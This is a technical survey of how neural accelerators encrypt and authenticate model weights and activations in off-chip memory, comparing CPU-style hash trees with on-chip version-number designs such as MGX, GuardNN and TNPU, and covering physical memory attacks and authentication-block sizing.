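# Neural accelerators that encrypt or obfuscate model weights in untrusted memory

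## Accelerator memory, the attacker and the basic cryptography

A neural accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large arrays of numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind; others include Google's tensor processing units and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones. A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input. An accelerator keeps both in memory chips outside the compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Anyone who can reach those chips, or the wires leading to them, may be able to copy a model that was expensive to train, or alter its behaviour by changing its weights.

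Designers protect the weights with encryption, which makes the stored weights unreadable without a key, and with obfuscation, which disguises them in a way that still lets the accelerator compute on them. Much of this work belongs to research on trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-protected areas whose contents the machine's owner and operating system should be unable to read or change. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 TEE designs for accelerators and found 30 exposed to physical attack because they left data unencrypted in some memory or on some link. The cryptography comes from CPU designs, especially Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), and is poorly suited to accelerators.

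### How a layer's data move

*SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) describes a basic layout shared by GPUs, reprogrammable chips and custom accelerators. An array of processing elements, each with a small private memory, shares a larger on-chip buffer. The whole model and its intermediate data are stored in DRAM outside the chip.

A layer's weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns takes up 134 MB at two bytes per number. The accelerator fetches one tile of the matrix, a piece small enough for the on-chip buffer, along with the matching input activations. It multiplies the two, adds the products to running sums and fetches the next tile. Once the sums are complete, it writes the layer's output activations to off-chip memory, and the next layer reads them back as its input. Inference, the use of a finished model, only reads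 the weights, while training also writes updated weights at each step (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020, *MgX*).

The buffer is far too small to hold the model. *Tunable Memory Protection for Secure Neural Processing Units* (Lee, Na and colleagues) simulates an NPU with 192 KB of on-chip memory, which the matrix above would fill about 680 times. Large language models are bigger still. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the size of a model with 70 billion weights as 140 GB in 16-bit numbers. Some chips have unusually large on-chip memories to reduce traffic to off-chip memory, but frontier models exceed the memory of any single device.

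When such a model generates text for one user, it reads its weights from memory for every token (a word or piece of a word) and uses each weight once per read. The arithmetic units therefore spend much of the time waiting for data. A 64-bit DRAM access also takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an on-chip calculation. Memory traffic is the bottleneck even without protection, so every extra byte that a protection scheme fetches slows the model further.

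### Who can reach the memory

The protection that cryptography offers against an attacker depends on where the attacker is relative to the encryption engine, a circuit on the compute die that encrypts data leaving the die and decrypts data entering it.

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | Side of the encryption engine |
|---|---|---|
| Passive bus probe | Copy data and addresses as they pass | Outside |
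| Active interposer | Also change, redirect or replay them | Outside |
| Trojan in the memory part | Read, change or replay whatever the part stores | Outside |
| Trojan in the on-die memory controller | Act as an interposer, or read and change plaintext | Outside or inside, depending on its place in the circuit |
| Software that disturbs memory cells | Flip a few bits without seeing them | Outside |

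Bus probes have become cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but they built a probe for server DDR5 memory for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An interposer sits in the signal path, so it can also alter what passes. In 2025, KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an interposer that cost less than 50 euros. Its builders, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), said a switch makes it redirect protected addresses to places the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory.

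Both devices attack CPU memory modules, which plug into sockets. Soldered graphics memory is harder to tap, but Wang and colleagues still consider it vulnerable to probing. They see minimal physical threat to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM inside a datacenter GPU's package.

A memory trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a memory part or in the path between memory and the arithmetic units. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022) considers a malicious memory module that intercepts signals between its own chips. It excludes attacks on circuits inside a chip's package, on the grounds that an attacker would have to desolder the package, strip away layers and tap wires at micrometre scale while the system runs. That is a good argument for ruling out tampering with a finished chip, but it is much weaker for circuits added during design or manufacture. Whether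 the attack is inside or outside the package hardly matters for the encryption engine, since a trojan in a DRAM die has access to the same ciphertext as a probe on the bus.

The memory controller is a harder case because it shares the die with the engine. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the SGX engine as an extension of the controller, which recognises protected addresses and routes those requests through the engine. A trojan between the engine and the chip's pins handles only ciphertext, but one on the other side of the engine handles data that the engine has already decrypted and checked, so encrypting off-chip memory cannot stop it.

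An attacker without physical access can also corrupt memory through software. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly activates a DRAM row until electrical interference flips bits in a neighbouring row. DDR4 modules refresh rows that appear to be under attack, which defeats the simplest patterns, but *Thunderhammer* (2025) describes further attacks that start from network cards and other attached devices. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues report fewer than ten flipped bits per 64-byte line in all demonstrated attacks.

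### Four separate properties

Confidentiality means that the attacker cannot learn the data. In a cold-boot attack, someone takes a single snapshot of DRAM from a locked device. If the weights are in plaintext, this breaks only confidentiality, because the attacker gets the model but changes nothing in memory, and one snapshot does not show the order in which the accelerator reads its data.

Integrity means that the accelerator detects altered data. A Rowhammer attack on memory that is encrypted but has no integrity check violates integrity without revealing the contents. The attack flips bits in an encrypted weight, and the accelerator computes with the damaged weight.

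Freshness means that a read returns the latest value written. Suppose a model's owner finds a fault and overwrites the weights with a corrected set, under the same key. An interposer that recorded the old ciphertext and its checksum can put both back. The accelerator accepts the faulty model because the checksum is genuine, so the attacker doesn't need to decrypt or forge anything. Activations offer many more chances for replay, because the accelerator overwrites them constantly.

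Address secrecy means that the attacker cannot tell which locations the accelerator reads and writes. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) broke only address secrecy. They recorded the unencrypted addresses on the memory bus of an SGX processor and recovered most of the sensitive data in a spell-checker and a database cache, although SGX encrypted the memory contents and protected them against tampering and replay. Gueron had explicitly said that the engine was not designed to prevent such traffic analysis. On an accelerator, the addresses can help an attacker find where each layer's weights are stored.

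### Direct encryption and counter mode

Direct encryption passes the data itself through a cipher, usually AES, which uses a secret key to turn each 16-byte block into another 16 bytes. In the simplest version, equal blocks produce equal ciphertexts everywhere in memory, so a long run of zero weights shows up as a repeating pattern. Server CPUs use the variants AES-XTS and AES-XEX, which mix the physical address into the calculation. Equal blocks at different addresses then produce different ciphertexts, but the same data at the same address still produces the same ciphertext.

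*TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major root cause of both the TEE.fail and the Battering RAM attacks. Chuang and colleagues used it to steal an attestation key, with which Intel hardware proves its identity to a remote user. They recorded the ciphertexts of a small lookup table in the signing code, then watched which ones reappeared during a signature. The same method would probably recover little of a model directly, because a block of weights can take far more values than an entry in a short table. The stolen key matters more, since it let the researchers pass the attestation check for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running workloads with no TEE protection. Vendor notices from Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) put such physical attacks out of scope.

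Counter mode (AES-CTR) avoids the repetition by never putting the data through the cipher. The engine encrypts the address together with a version number, a value that changes with each write to that address. The result is a pad, which the engine combines with the data by XOR, an operation that flips each data bit wherever the pad has a 1:

ciphertext = data XOR AES(key; address, version)

XORing the ciphertext with the same pad restores the data. One AES operation yields 16 bytes of pad, so SGX performs four for each 64-byte line and adds a two-bit index to make the four inputs differ. Counter mode also makes reads fast when the version number is already on the chip, because the engine can compute the pad while the ciphertext is still coming from DRAM. Only the XOR remains when the ciphertext arrives, whereas direct encryption can only start decrypting at that point.

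The method must never use the same pad twice. If two pieces of data share a pad, the pad cancels out when their ciphertexts are XORed, leaving the XOR of the data. Pads differ across memory because of the address and over time because of the version number, neither of which has to be secret.

Counter mode does not protect integrity. Flipping a ciphertext bit flips the same bit of the decrypted data and changes nothing else. In a 16-bit floating-point weight, the highest exponent bit is 0 for any value between −2 and 2, and flipping it turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655. The attacker must know the number format and the weight's location, but not the key or the original value. Under AES-XTS, the same flip would scramble a whole 16-byte block, or eight such weights, but the attacker could not control the result.

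### Authentication tags and the hash tree

To detect changes, the engine stores an authentication tag with each block, a short checksum that nobody can compute without a second secret key:

tag = keyed hash(ciphertext, address, version)

On a read, the engine recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. The tag also covers the block's address, so a valid block moved elsewhere fails the check. SGX uses 56-bit tags, so a blind forgery has a one in 2<sup>56</sup> chance of success. After one failure, the engine drops the data and locks the memory controller, and the machine must restart with new keys. Gueron estimates that, at one millisecond per restart, a successful forgery on one machine would take about two million years.

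A replay attack defeats the tag if the version number is also stored in off-chip memory. The attacker restores the old ciphertext, tag and version number together at the same address, and the tag check passes. Rowhammer flips too few bits to do this, as Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues point out, but an interposer or a memory trojan can. The engine therefore needs a trustworthy record of the current version numbers, and a CPU has far too many of them to keep on the die.

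A hash tree solves the problem with a small amount of on-chip storage. In SGX, eight version numbers share one 64-byte line with a tag. That tag depends on a counter in the level above, where eight counters again share a line and a tag, and so on up to a few kilobytes of counters on the die. Each write advances the counters along the path to the top. If an attacker restores an old version number, the tag on its line no longer matches, because the counter above has advanced. Restoring that counter as well only moves the mismatch up one level, and the attacker cannot alter the top level because it is on the die. The engine must also check a line before updating it. Otherwise it would compute a fresh, valid tag over neighbouring version numbers that the attacker had replayed.

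The original form, the Merkle tree, builds its hashes from the data blocks. *A Write-Friendly and Fast-Recovery Scheme for Security Metadata in NVM* (2019) contrasts it with the Bonsai Merkle tree, which starts from the version numbers and is much smaller. Protecting the version numbers is enough because every data tag already depends on one.

### What the CPU method costs

SGX keeps a 56-bit (7-byte) version number for every 64 bytes of data. This adds 10.9 percent to storage and bandwidth, which Hua and colleagues round to 11 percent. Tags of the same size double this overhead. Intel's layout uses 24 MB for version numbers and tags and 1.7 MB for the tree to protect 96 MB of data, an overhead of about 27 percent. If none of the needed values are in the engine's cache, one read accesses six lines of DRAM: the data, the tag, the version number and three levels of the tree.

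A larger memory needs a deeper tree. For 140 GB of weights, the version numbers alone would take about 15 GB. The same eight-way tree would need eight levels instead of the four in SGX, and an uncached read would access ten lines.

This slows CPUs only modestly because programs tend to return to the same data, so the version numbers are often already in the engine's cache. Gueron measured slowdowns of 2.2 to 14 percent on one benchmark program, averaging 5.5 percent. An accelerator streaming weights benefits less from the cache, because a line of version numbers serves eight consecutive lines of data and is not needed again until the next pass through the model. On the simulated NPU of Lee and colleagues, CPU-style protection raised execution time by 21.5 percent on average. Limiting the tree to the memory that the NPU used recovered more of that loss than any of their other changes. Hua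 and colleagues report slowdowns of 20 to 30 percent for general-purpose schemes.

Zuo and colleagues found a much larger penalty on a simulated GPU, where instructions per cycle fell by 45 to 54 percent during matrix multiplication. That result depends heavily on the encryption hardware they assumed, which was six AES engines at 8 GB/s each on a chip whose memory bus carries more than 160 GB/s. The AES unit in Gueron's design processes 16 bytes per cycle at up to 3.2 GHz, or about 51 GB/s. Using faster engines, or more of them, can remove the part of the loss caused by limited encryption throughput, but it takes more die area and power. It doesn't reduce the memory traffic for version numbers, tags and the tree.

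One way to store version numbers in less space is to use split counters. Each 4 KB page has one long counter and each of its 64 lines has a short one, all packed into a single line. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) puts the storage overhead at 1.56 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for full-size counters. When a short counter overflows, the engine has to re-encrypt the page, but this would rarely happen with weights that nobody rewrites. The tags and a smaller tree still take up space.

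To extend encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, server CPU manufacturers gave up the replay protection of the older SGX and switched to deterministic encryption, according to Chuang and colleagues. *SecDDR* proposes to restore replay protection without an integrity tree by encrypting each tag on the bus with a counter that the processor and the memory module advance in step. In simulation, its performance was within 1 percent of encryption alone. But it puts part of the security logic in the module's DRAM chips, so the scheme has to trust that those chips contain no trojan.

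Accelerators move data in tiles of kilobytes or megabytes, so storing a version number for every 64 bytes mostly repeats the same value. A network also writes its tensors in a regular enough order that the chip, unlike a CPU, can often compute the current version number. The accelerator then needs neither the stored numbers nor the tree.

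## Freshness from version numbers computed on the chip

A CPU has to store a version number for every 64-byte line because nobody can predict which lines a program will write, or how often. A neural accelerator follows a list of operations that a compiler produces before the network runs, and that list fixes when the chip writes each tensor to memory and reads it back. MGX, a design by Hua and colleagues, uses the list to work out how many times the chip has written each tensor, and recomputes the right version number from that count at every read.

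MGX needs far less storage for version numbers than SGX. A 16 GB memory contains about 268 million 64-byte lines (2<sup>34</sup> bytes divided by 2<sup>6</sup>). At SGX's seven bytes per line, their version numbers take up about 1.9 GB, not counting the tree. MGX keeps one eight-byte number for each layer's activations and one for all the weights, so a network with 127 layers needs 128 numbers, or 1 KB.

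Encryption and tags work as before. Each pad also depends on the address, so a whole tensor can share one version number without two blocks sharing a pad. The version numbers need not be secret, but they stay on the die so that an attacker cannot change them.

### Two conditions on the version number

Hua and colleagues reduce the problem to two requirements:

- **Security:** each write to a given address must use a different version number.
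- **Correctness:** a read must use the same version number as the most recent write to that address.

Breaking the security condition helps an attacker, because the engine reuses a pad, and an old block passes the tag check when its version number repeats. If the correctness condition is broken, the engine computes the wrong pad, the data decrypt to noise and the tag check fails, which mostly stops the machine from working.

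Neither condition restricts the order of reads. Reading a block does not change its version number, so the accelerator can read a tensor backwards, repeatedly, or at addresses that depend on the data. It can also write in any order, provided it writes to each address at most once per version number. It can skip writing to an address if it never reads that address later.

Hua and colleagues tried this on a video decoder, which processes frames out of display order and rereads earlier ones for reference. The decoder takes its version number from the frame number and a count of the videos it has loaded. In simulation, it wrote each location in the output buffer only once per frame, so its irregular reads caused no problems.

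### A three-layer example

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea with a few counters on the accelerator. An input counter goes up by one with each new input. A write counter resets to zero with each new input and goes up by one with every operation that writes activations, which the paper calls features. A weight counter goes up when the user loads new weights. The version number for activations combines the input and write counters, while the version number for weights comes from the weight counter alone.

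In an example network with three layers, 2.1 means the version number that joins input number 2 and write number 1. Storing the input counts as write 0.

| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Load weights | – | All three weight matrices, version 1 |
| Load first input | – | Input, 1.0 |
| Layer 1 | Weights, 1; input, 1.0 | Output of layer 1, 1.1 |
| Layer 2 | Weights, 1; output of layer 1, 1.1 | Output of layer 2, 1.2 |
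| Layer 3 | Weights, 1; output of layer 2, 1.2 | Output of layer 3, 1.3 |
| Load second input | – | Input, 2.0 |
| Layer 1 | Weights, 1; input, 2.0 | Output of layer 1, 2.1 |

To save memory, the accelerator might put the output of layer 2 where the input used to be. That address then receives versions 1.0, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.2, which never repeat.

Suppose an interposer saves the output of layer 1 for the first input, together with its tag, and puts both back while the accelerator is processing the second input. The engine checks the block against version 2.1, but the old tag depends on version 1.1, so the check fails. The engine reads only the block and its tag from off-chip memory to perform this check.

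The weights keep version 1 until the model changes, however many times the accelerator reads them. This is safe because reusing a pad is dangerous only when the engine encrypts different data with it. Rereading the same ciphertext gives an attacker probing the bus no new information.

The accelerator often has to write a layer's output more than once. If a matrix is too big for the on-chip buffer, the accelerator multiplies one part of it, writes out partial sums, reads them back later and adds the rest. In MGX's worked example, two input matrices have version *n*. The accelerator writes the partial sums with version *n* + 1, reads them back with the same number, and writes the final sums with version *n* + 2. The version number therefore has to increase with each write, and the layer number alone is enough only when each layer writes its output once. Hua and colleagues estimate that a chip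 running 1,000 inputs per second through a 1,000-layer network would take 280,000 years to exhaust a 64-bit version number, after which it would have to re-encrypt its memory under a new key.

In training, the forward pass is the same except that the accelerator keeps every layer's output for the backward pass. The backward pass goes from the last layer to the first, computing gradients, which determine how to adjust each weight. It rereads the saved outputs, which changes no version numbers, writes one gradient tensor for each activation tensor, and rewrites every weight once. In the example, layer 3's weights move to version 2 while layers 1 and 2 are still at version 1, and by the end of the pass all three are at version 2. One weight counter is still enough because the schedule determines which layers have already changed.

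MGX gives gradients their own counters and uses different prefix bits for weights, activations and gradients, so their version numbers are never the same, even if one kind of data is later stored at an address that held another. GuardNN lets each gradient tensor reuse the version number of the matching activations, on the grounds that the two are at different addresses.

### Who supplies the version number

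In MGX, a program on a trusted control processor inside the accelerator computes the version number for every read and write. The user checks that program through attestation before sending any data. Some accelerators leave more of the scheduling to the host CPU, so the scheduling software has to run inside a TEE on the CPU, which makes the trusted computing base much larger.

GuardNN avoids trusting the host. The accelerator numbers all writes with its own counters, but for reads of activations, the host supplies the write count through the SetReadCTR instruction. The host already has the network's graph and can tell which earlier layer produced each tensor, so the accelerator doesn't have to track this.

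In GuardNN's encryption-only mode, a malicious host can supply the wrong count for a read, and the engine then decrypts the activations to noise and continues computing. The host can also run the layers in the wrong order. In both cases, the user receives a wrong answer without warning. But the host does not obtain the plaintext, because no GuardNN instruction outputs any, and results leave the chip encrypted under a key that only the remote user and the accelerator share. The host also cannot make the engine reuse a pad by supplying wrong read counts, because pads for new data depend on the on-chip counters.

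In a CPU enclave, confidentiality depends on integrity, because the program inside can output secrets and an attacker who alters it can make it do so. GuardNN avoids this dependence by having a very small instruction set.

The argument has two weak points. First, the shared version numbers for gradients are safe only if gradients and activations never occupy the same address. The untrusted host allocates resources, so the accelerator would need to enforce that separation itself, and the paper does not describe a check. Second, GuardNN assumes a single remote user who owns both the model and the inputs. That assumption does not fit a company that sells access to its model, because its customers must be able to decrypt the outputs but not the weights.

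Turning on integrity protection adds tags, but a host working with an interposer could still supply an old write count and restore the old data that match it, and the tag check would pass. GuardNN hashes every instruction with its operands and signs the hash along with the output, so the user can see that the sequence was wrong. Freshness against this combined attack depends on the user checking the signed record after the computation has finished.

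*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different kind of chip, the phone or car processor in which an NPU shares its memory with the CPU. Software in a CPU enclave keeps a table with one version number per tensor. While a layer is in progress, the software splits the output's entry into one version number per tile, then merges them once every tile has been written the same number of times. Each command that moves data into or out of the NPU includes the version number as a parameter. The tables average 1.3 KB and reach 7.5 KB for the most memory-intensive workload.

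*SeDA* (2025), a later accelerator design, describes TNPU as generating its version numbers in an on-chip cache. In the original TNPU paper, the version-number table is in off-chip memory, inside a 128 MB region protected by a conventional hash tree. The NPU's data are outside that region, so the tree stays small and the engine consults it once per tile or tensor instead of once per line.

TNPU also differs in using AES-XTS and including the version number only in the tag. The same data written to the same address under the same key therefore produces the same ciphertext, a weakness that TEE.fail exploited on server CPUs. However, a mistake in the version table does less damage than it would in counter mode. A repeated number would let an attacker replay an old block, but would not reveal the XOR of two plaintext blocks.

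### Results from one prototype and three simulations

GuardNN is the only one of the three with a hardware prototype. Hua and colleagues added encryption, but no tags, to an open-source accelerator on a reprogrammable chip and ran four image-recognition networks in eight configurations. Encryption slowed the networks by 0.2 to 3.1 percent, mostly because the three AES engines could not always keep up with the memory. Adding a fourth engine reduced the maximum slowdown to 1.9 percent. The key exchange at the start of a session took 23 milliseconds, and loading the largest network's weights took another 43. The researchers present the prototype mainly as a functional demonstration because the chip could not securely attest its own configuration.

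The remaining figures come from simulation. The baseline in each study is a CPU-style scheme that stores version numbers off-chip and protects them with a tree.

| Design | Slowdown, CPU-style | Slowdown, new design | Extra traffic, CPU-style | Extra traffic, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN, inference, with tags | 25% | About 5% | 35.3% | 2.4% |
| MGX, inference | 24–32% (with training) | 3.2% | 36% | 2.4% |
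| TNPU, smaller of two NPUs | 21.1% | 9.0% | 23.3% | 12.3% |

GuardNN reports its slowdown inconsistently, even in the published conference version. The text gives the average as "1.05%" for inference and "1.07%" for training, but the comparison table lists 1.05 times for VGG, an image-recognition network, and the accompanying discussion calls this "only 5% overhead". Both numbers could be right if VGG were unusually slow. However, the passage that gives the averages also puts the conventional scheme's slowdown at 1.25 times, so the percent sign is probably a misprint for a multiplication sign. Five percent is therefore the safer figure.

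Hua and colleagues simulated MGX on a large accelerator based on Google's first TPU and a small one resembling a phone NPU. MGX slowed training by 4.7 percent. An early preprint had reported less than 1 percent for both inference and training, but it used a single accelerator design. The published study covers more networks and should replace it. The researchers also tested the two main changes separately. With version numbers computed on the chip but a tag still kept for every 64 bytes, the average slowdown was 8 percent for inference and 12 percent for training. With larger tagged blocks but stored version numbers, it was 16 and 20 percent. On-chip version numbers therefore reduce the slowdown more, but both changes are needed to get it below 5 percent.

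TNPU removes the stored version numbers for the NPU's data but keeps an eight-byte tag for every 64 bytes. These tags increase traffic by up to 12.5 percent and account for nearly all of TNPU's remaining overhead. Lee and colleagues also simulated several NPUs sharing one encryption engine. With three of the smaller NPUs, TNPU's advantage over the conventional scheme grew from 10.0 to 13.3 percent, because more NPUs were competing for the conventional scheme's small cache of version numbers.

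The evidence is weakest for training. The MGX simulator had no operation for updating weights, so its 4.7 percent figure for training omits the step that rewrites the whole model. The workloads were also small. TNPU's largest occupied 75.6 MB, and the main language model in the MGX and GuardNN tests was BERT, a text encoder that does not generate text token by token. The reduction in traffic should carry over to larger models because it follows from the sizes of the version numbers and tags, but the slowdowns depend on each chip's balance between computation and memory bandwidth.

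### What happens without freshness

An attack on server CPUs shows the risk of encrypting memory without guaranteeing freshness. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed the attack, which affects three confidential-computing technologies that lack this guarantee, Intel's TDX and Scalable SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The attackers place a small circuit board, with parts costing $159, between the processor and a memory module. The board drops selected writes, so the processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly.

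On TDX, the researchers used discarded writes to take control of the tables that map a protected virtual machine's memory. They could then switch another customer's machine into debug mode and read its memory in plaintext. They could also make their own machine pass attestation as if it were running someone else's trusted software. Intel offers a stronger mode with cryptographic integrity checks. This mode prevents tampering between machines with different keys but does not prevent the forged attestation, because an integrity check cannot detect old data that the processor wrote under the same key.

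DDRop requires brief physical access to the server once, after which the attacker works through software and must control the operating system or the layer beneath it. It was built for DDR5 modules in CPU servers and targeted control structures, not model weights. If an accelerator's memory protection had the same gap, an attacker could keep faulty weights in place by discarding the writes when the model's owner loads corrected ones. Discarding a write of activations could make the accelerator compute one user's answer from another user's data.

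On-chip version numbers close this gap. The accelerator's counter goes up whether or not the write reaches the memory, so the next read uses the new number. With tags, the engine detects the old block. In GuardNN's encryption-only mode, the old block decrypts to noise, which the accelerator then uses in its computation. The attacker can't make it compute with chosen old contents, but the user gets no warning. DDRop has no writes to discard for weights that are already in memory and never change.

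### Where the schedule stops being predictable

Much of the irregularity in modern networks does not disrupt the version numbers. Dynamic pruning, for example, skips calculations that contribute little to the output for a particular input. Hua and colleagues emulated MGX with several kinds of pruning on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. With one common format for sparse data, the number of accesses to activations ranged from 1.94 million to 2.24 million depending on the image. The version numbers still matched because the accelerator never reads an activation it skipped writing.

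Partial updates are a problem. A recommendation model has huge lookup tables, and each training step may change only the rows that its examples used. If one version number covers the whole table and goes up at every step, it becomes wrong for the unchanged rows. The accelerator must either rewrite the entire table or keep a number for each row, which brings back much of the storage that MGX removed. MGX and GuardNN both report inference results for a recommendation model, but not training results.

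The same question arises at a coarser scale in expert-routed language models, where a small network sends each token to a few of many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. During inference, this choice affects only which weights the accelerator reads, so one constant version number covers them all. During training, an expert that receives no tokens might keep its old weights while the others change. Giving each expert its own version number would solve this and take little storage. A model with 60 layers of 256 experts would need 15,360 numbers, or about 123 KB at eight bytes each. None of the three studies includes such a model.

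Version numbers are harder to assign for the KV cache of a language model. For each token processed, the model stores vectors called keys and values in every layer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. The cache grows until the conversation ends. If each tag covers only one token, a single version number per conversation should be enough, because the accelerator writes each entry only once. If a tag covers several tokens, the accelerator has to replace it as each token arrives, so two or more valid tags exist for the same address and version number. An attacker could then restore the shorter block with its earlier tag.

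*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small record on the chip for every stream of keys, values or activations. The record contains a generation number, the number of units written so far and the current state of a running cryptographic checksum. Restoring a shorter stream fails because the length no longer matches, and a new generation number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier conversation. The design protects the integrity of the weights, activations and cache but does not keep them confidential.

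Each record takes 348 bits, and the tested table of 1,024 records occupies 44 KiB. If every layer had one stream of keys and one of values, a model with 80 layers would use 160 records per conversation, and the seventh conversation would overflow the table. When the table is full, SILK encrypts and authenticates idle records, moves them off-chip, and uses a trusted directory to reject stale copies. No record left the chip during the timing tests, so it is unknown how much this would slow a busy server.

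Servers also share cached blocks between conversations that begin with the same text. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that these blocks have no integrity check between uses, and proposes hashing each block when it is complete and checking the block against that hash at every reuse. A finished block never changes, so a trusted hash of its contents guarantees freshness without a version number. However, the hash is stored in the serving software's records, so an attacker who can also alter those records can defeat the check.

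Hardware caches may be a bigger obstacle than any particular network. MGX assumes that the accelerator's program controls when data are written to memory. GPUs and CPUs have caches that write a line back whenever they need the space, so the number of writes to an address depends on what else the chip is doing. TNPU has this problem when its CPU accesses a tensor, and makes those accesses bypass the CPU's caches because the caches have nowhere to store a version number. *SoftVN* (2022) extends the approach to ordinary processors by letting software supply version numbers, but only for large data structures with simple access patterns. A general-purpose chip would probably need computed version numbers for weights and other large tensors, and a conventional tree for everything else.

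## How much data each authentication tag covers

Computing version numbers on the chip removes most of the stored security data, but the tags remain. Each tag covers a group of bytes called an authentication block, and the engine can't check the tag until it has the whole block. An eight-byte tag adds 12.5 percent to the traffic for a 64-byte block, but only 1.6 percent for a 512-byte block. A model with 140 GB of weights would need 17.5 GB of tags with 64-byte blocks, or 2.2 GB with 512-byte blocks.

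Larger blocks can make the accelerator fetch and hash data it doesn't need, because checking a tag requires the whole block. This is rarely a problem for weights, because how each layer will read them is known at compile time, so the compiler can choose blocks that match the tiles. Activations are harder to divide into blocks, because one layer writes them and another reads them, often in tiles of a different shape.

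### One convolution tile and five block sizes

A convolution, the main operation in image-recognition networks, computes each output value from a small window of input values. With a 3-by-3 window, a 32-by-32 tile of outputs needs a 34-by-34 tile of inputs, which covers the same positions plus a border one value wide. Neighbouring input tiles therefore overlap in a strip two values wide.

Suppose the previous layer wrote this tensor in 32-by-32 tiles and stored one tag for each. The input tile covers one of these blocks completely and overlaps the edges of its eight neighbours. The accelerator has to fetch all nine blocks, or 9,216 values, to use 1,156. Over the whole tensor, it fetches and checks each interior block nine times.

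Smaller blocks reduce the unneeded data but increase the number of tags. The table assumes one byte per value, eight-byte tags and blocks that line up with the 32-by-32 tiles. Without protection, the accelerator would fetch 1,156 bytes.

| Block size | Blocks fetched | Data (bytes) | Tags (bytes) | Total (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 9 | 9,216 | 72 | 9,288 |
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 4,096 | 128 | 4,224 |
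| 8 × 8 | 36 | 2,304 | 288 | 2,592 |
| 4 × 4 | 100 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 2 × 2 | 324 | 1,296 | 2,592 | 3,888 |

Even the best of these more than doubles the traffic. Real tensors can need less extra traffic because they consist of many such grids, called channels, and a block can extend through the channels instead of across the grid. With 64 channels, a 64-byte block could hold the values of every channel at a single position. The accelerator would then fetch no unneeded data, but tags would still add the full 12.5 percent.

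The accelerator can also retag a tensor between layers, which researchers call rehashing. It reads the tensor back, checks it and computes new tags for blocks that suit the next layer. This requires an extra pass over the tensor.

### One tag for a whole layer

*Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) avoids storing a tag for each block by combining all the tags of a layer into one. *Securator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) presents the same design with much of the same text, so the two papers count as one line of evidence. The later paper, which appeared at a computer architecture conference, includes a longer security analysis, more networks and a proof of concept on a reprogrammable chip.

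For every 64-byte block, the chip computes a 32-byte tag from a secret chip identifier, the block's position, its version number and its contents. It XORs the tag into a register and doesn't store it anywhere else. One register collects the tags of everything a layer writes. A second collects the tags of partial sums that the layer reads back, and a third collects the tags of the finished output when the next layer reads it for the first time. Every version that the chip writes should come back once, so at the end:

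write register = read-back register XOR first-read register

The order of the tags does not affect the result. If a layer writes two blocks with tags *a* and *b*, the next layer can read them in either order and still get *a* XOR *b*. The next layer can therefore use different tiles, provided it reads every block.

Shrivastava and Sarangi tested the design on their own simulator, which they had validated against SCALE-Sim, a widely used accelerator simulator. They simulated a small NPU, similar to the one in the TNPU study, running five image-recognition networks. The preprint reports a 16 percent speedup over TNPU, and the later paper reports 20.56 percent. In the preprint, TNPU runs 22 percent slower than an unprotected chip and a CPU-style design runs 32 percent slower, while in the later paper these slowdowns are 27 and 45 percent. Both papers list the same simulated chip and networks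 for this comparison, and the later one does not explain the change.

### Searching for block shapes

*SecureLoop* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2023) keeps a separate tag for each block and searches for better block sizes. It extends Timeloop, a tool that searches for the best order and tile sizes for running a layer. SecureLoop first adds the overhead of encryption to every off-chip access. It then uses modular arithmetic to calculate how blocks of each size would line up with a layer's tiles. Finally, it adjusts the schedules of neighbouring layers together by simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

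Across several networks, the schedules it found ran up to 33.2 percent faster than those from a conventional scheduler that ignored encryption overhead. Lee and colleagues also point out that encryption hardware can be large relative to a small accelerator. Three of the fastest engines would use 416,700 logic gates, about 35 percent of the logic in Eyeriss, a low-power research chip.

SecureLoop flattens each tile into a row of values and cuts the row into equal pieces, which rules out many block shapes. *SquareLoop*, by Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues, searches more shapes and models memory more realistically. In the paper's example, one layer writes a 12-by-12 tensor in 4-by-4 tiles and the next reads it in 6-by-6 tiles. SecureLoop chooses 2-by-4 blocks, which makes the second layer read 24 tags and 48 unneeded values. With 2-by-2 blocks, the second layer reads 36 tags but no unneeded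 values.

The example's totals of 72 and 36 assume that a tag is the same size as one value. With one-byte values and eight-byte tags, the totals would be 240 and 288 bytes, and SecureLoop's choice would be better. The 2-by-2 blocks win only if the data at each position takes up more than a quarter as much space as a tag. This is common in tensors with many channels, but avoiding all unneeded reads does not always give the lowest total.

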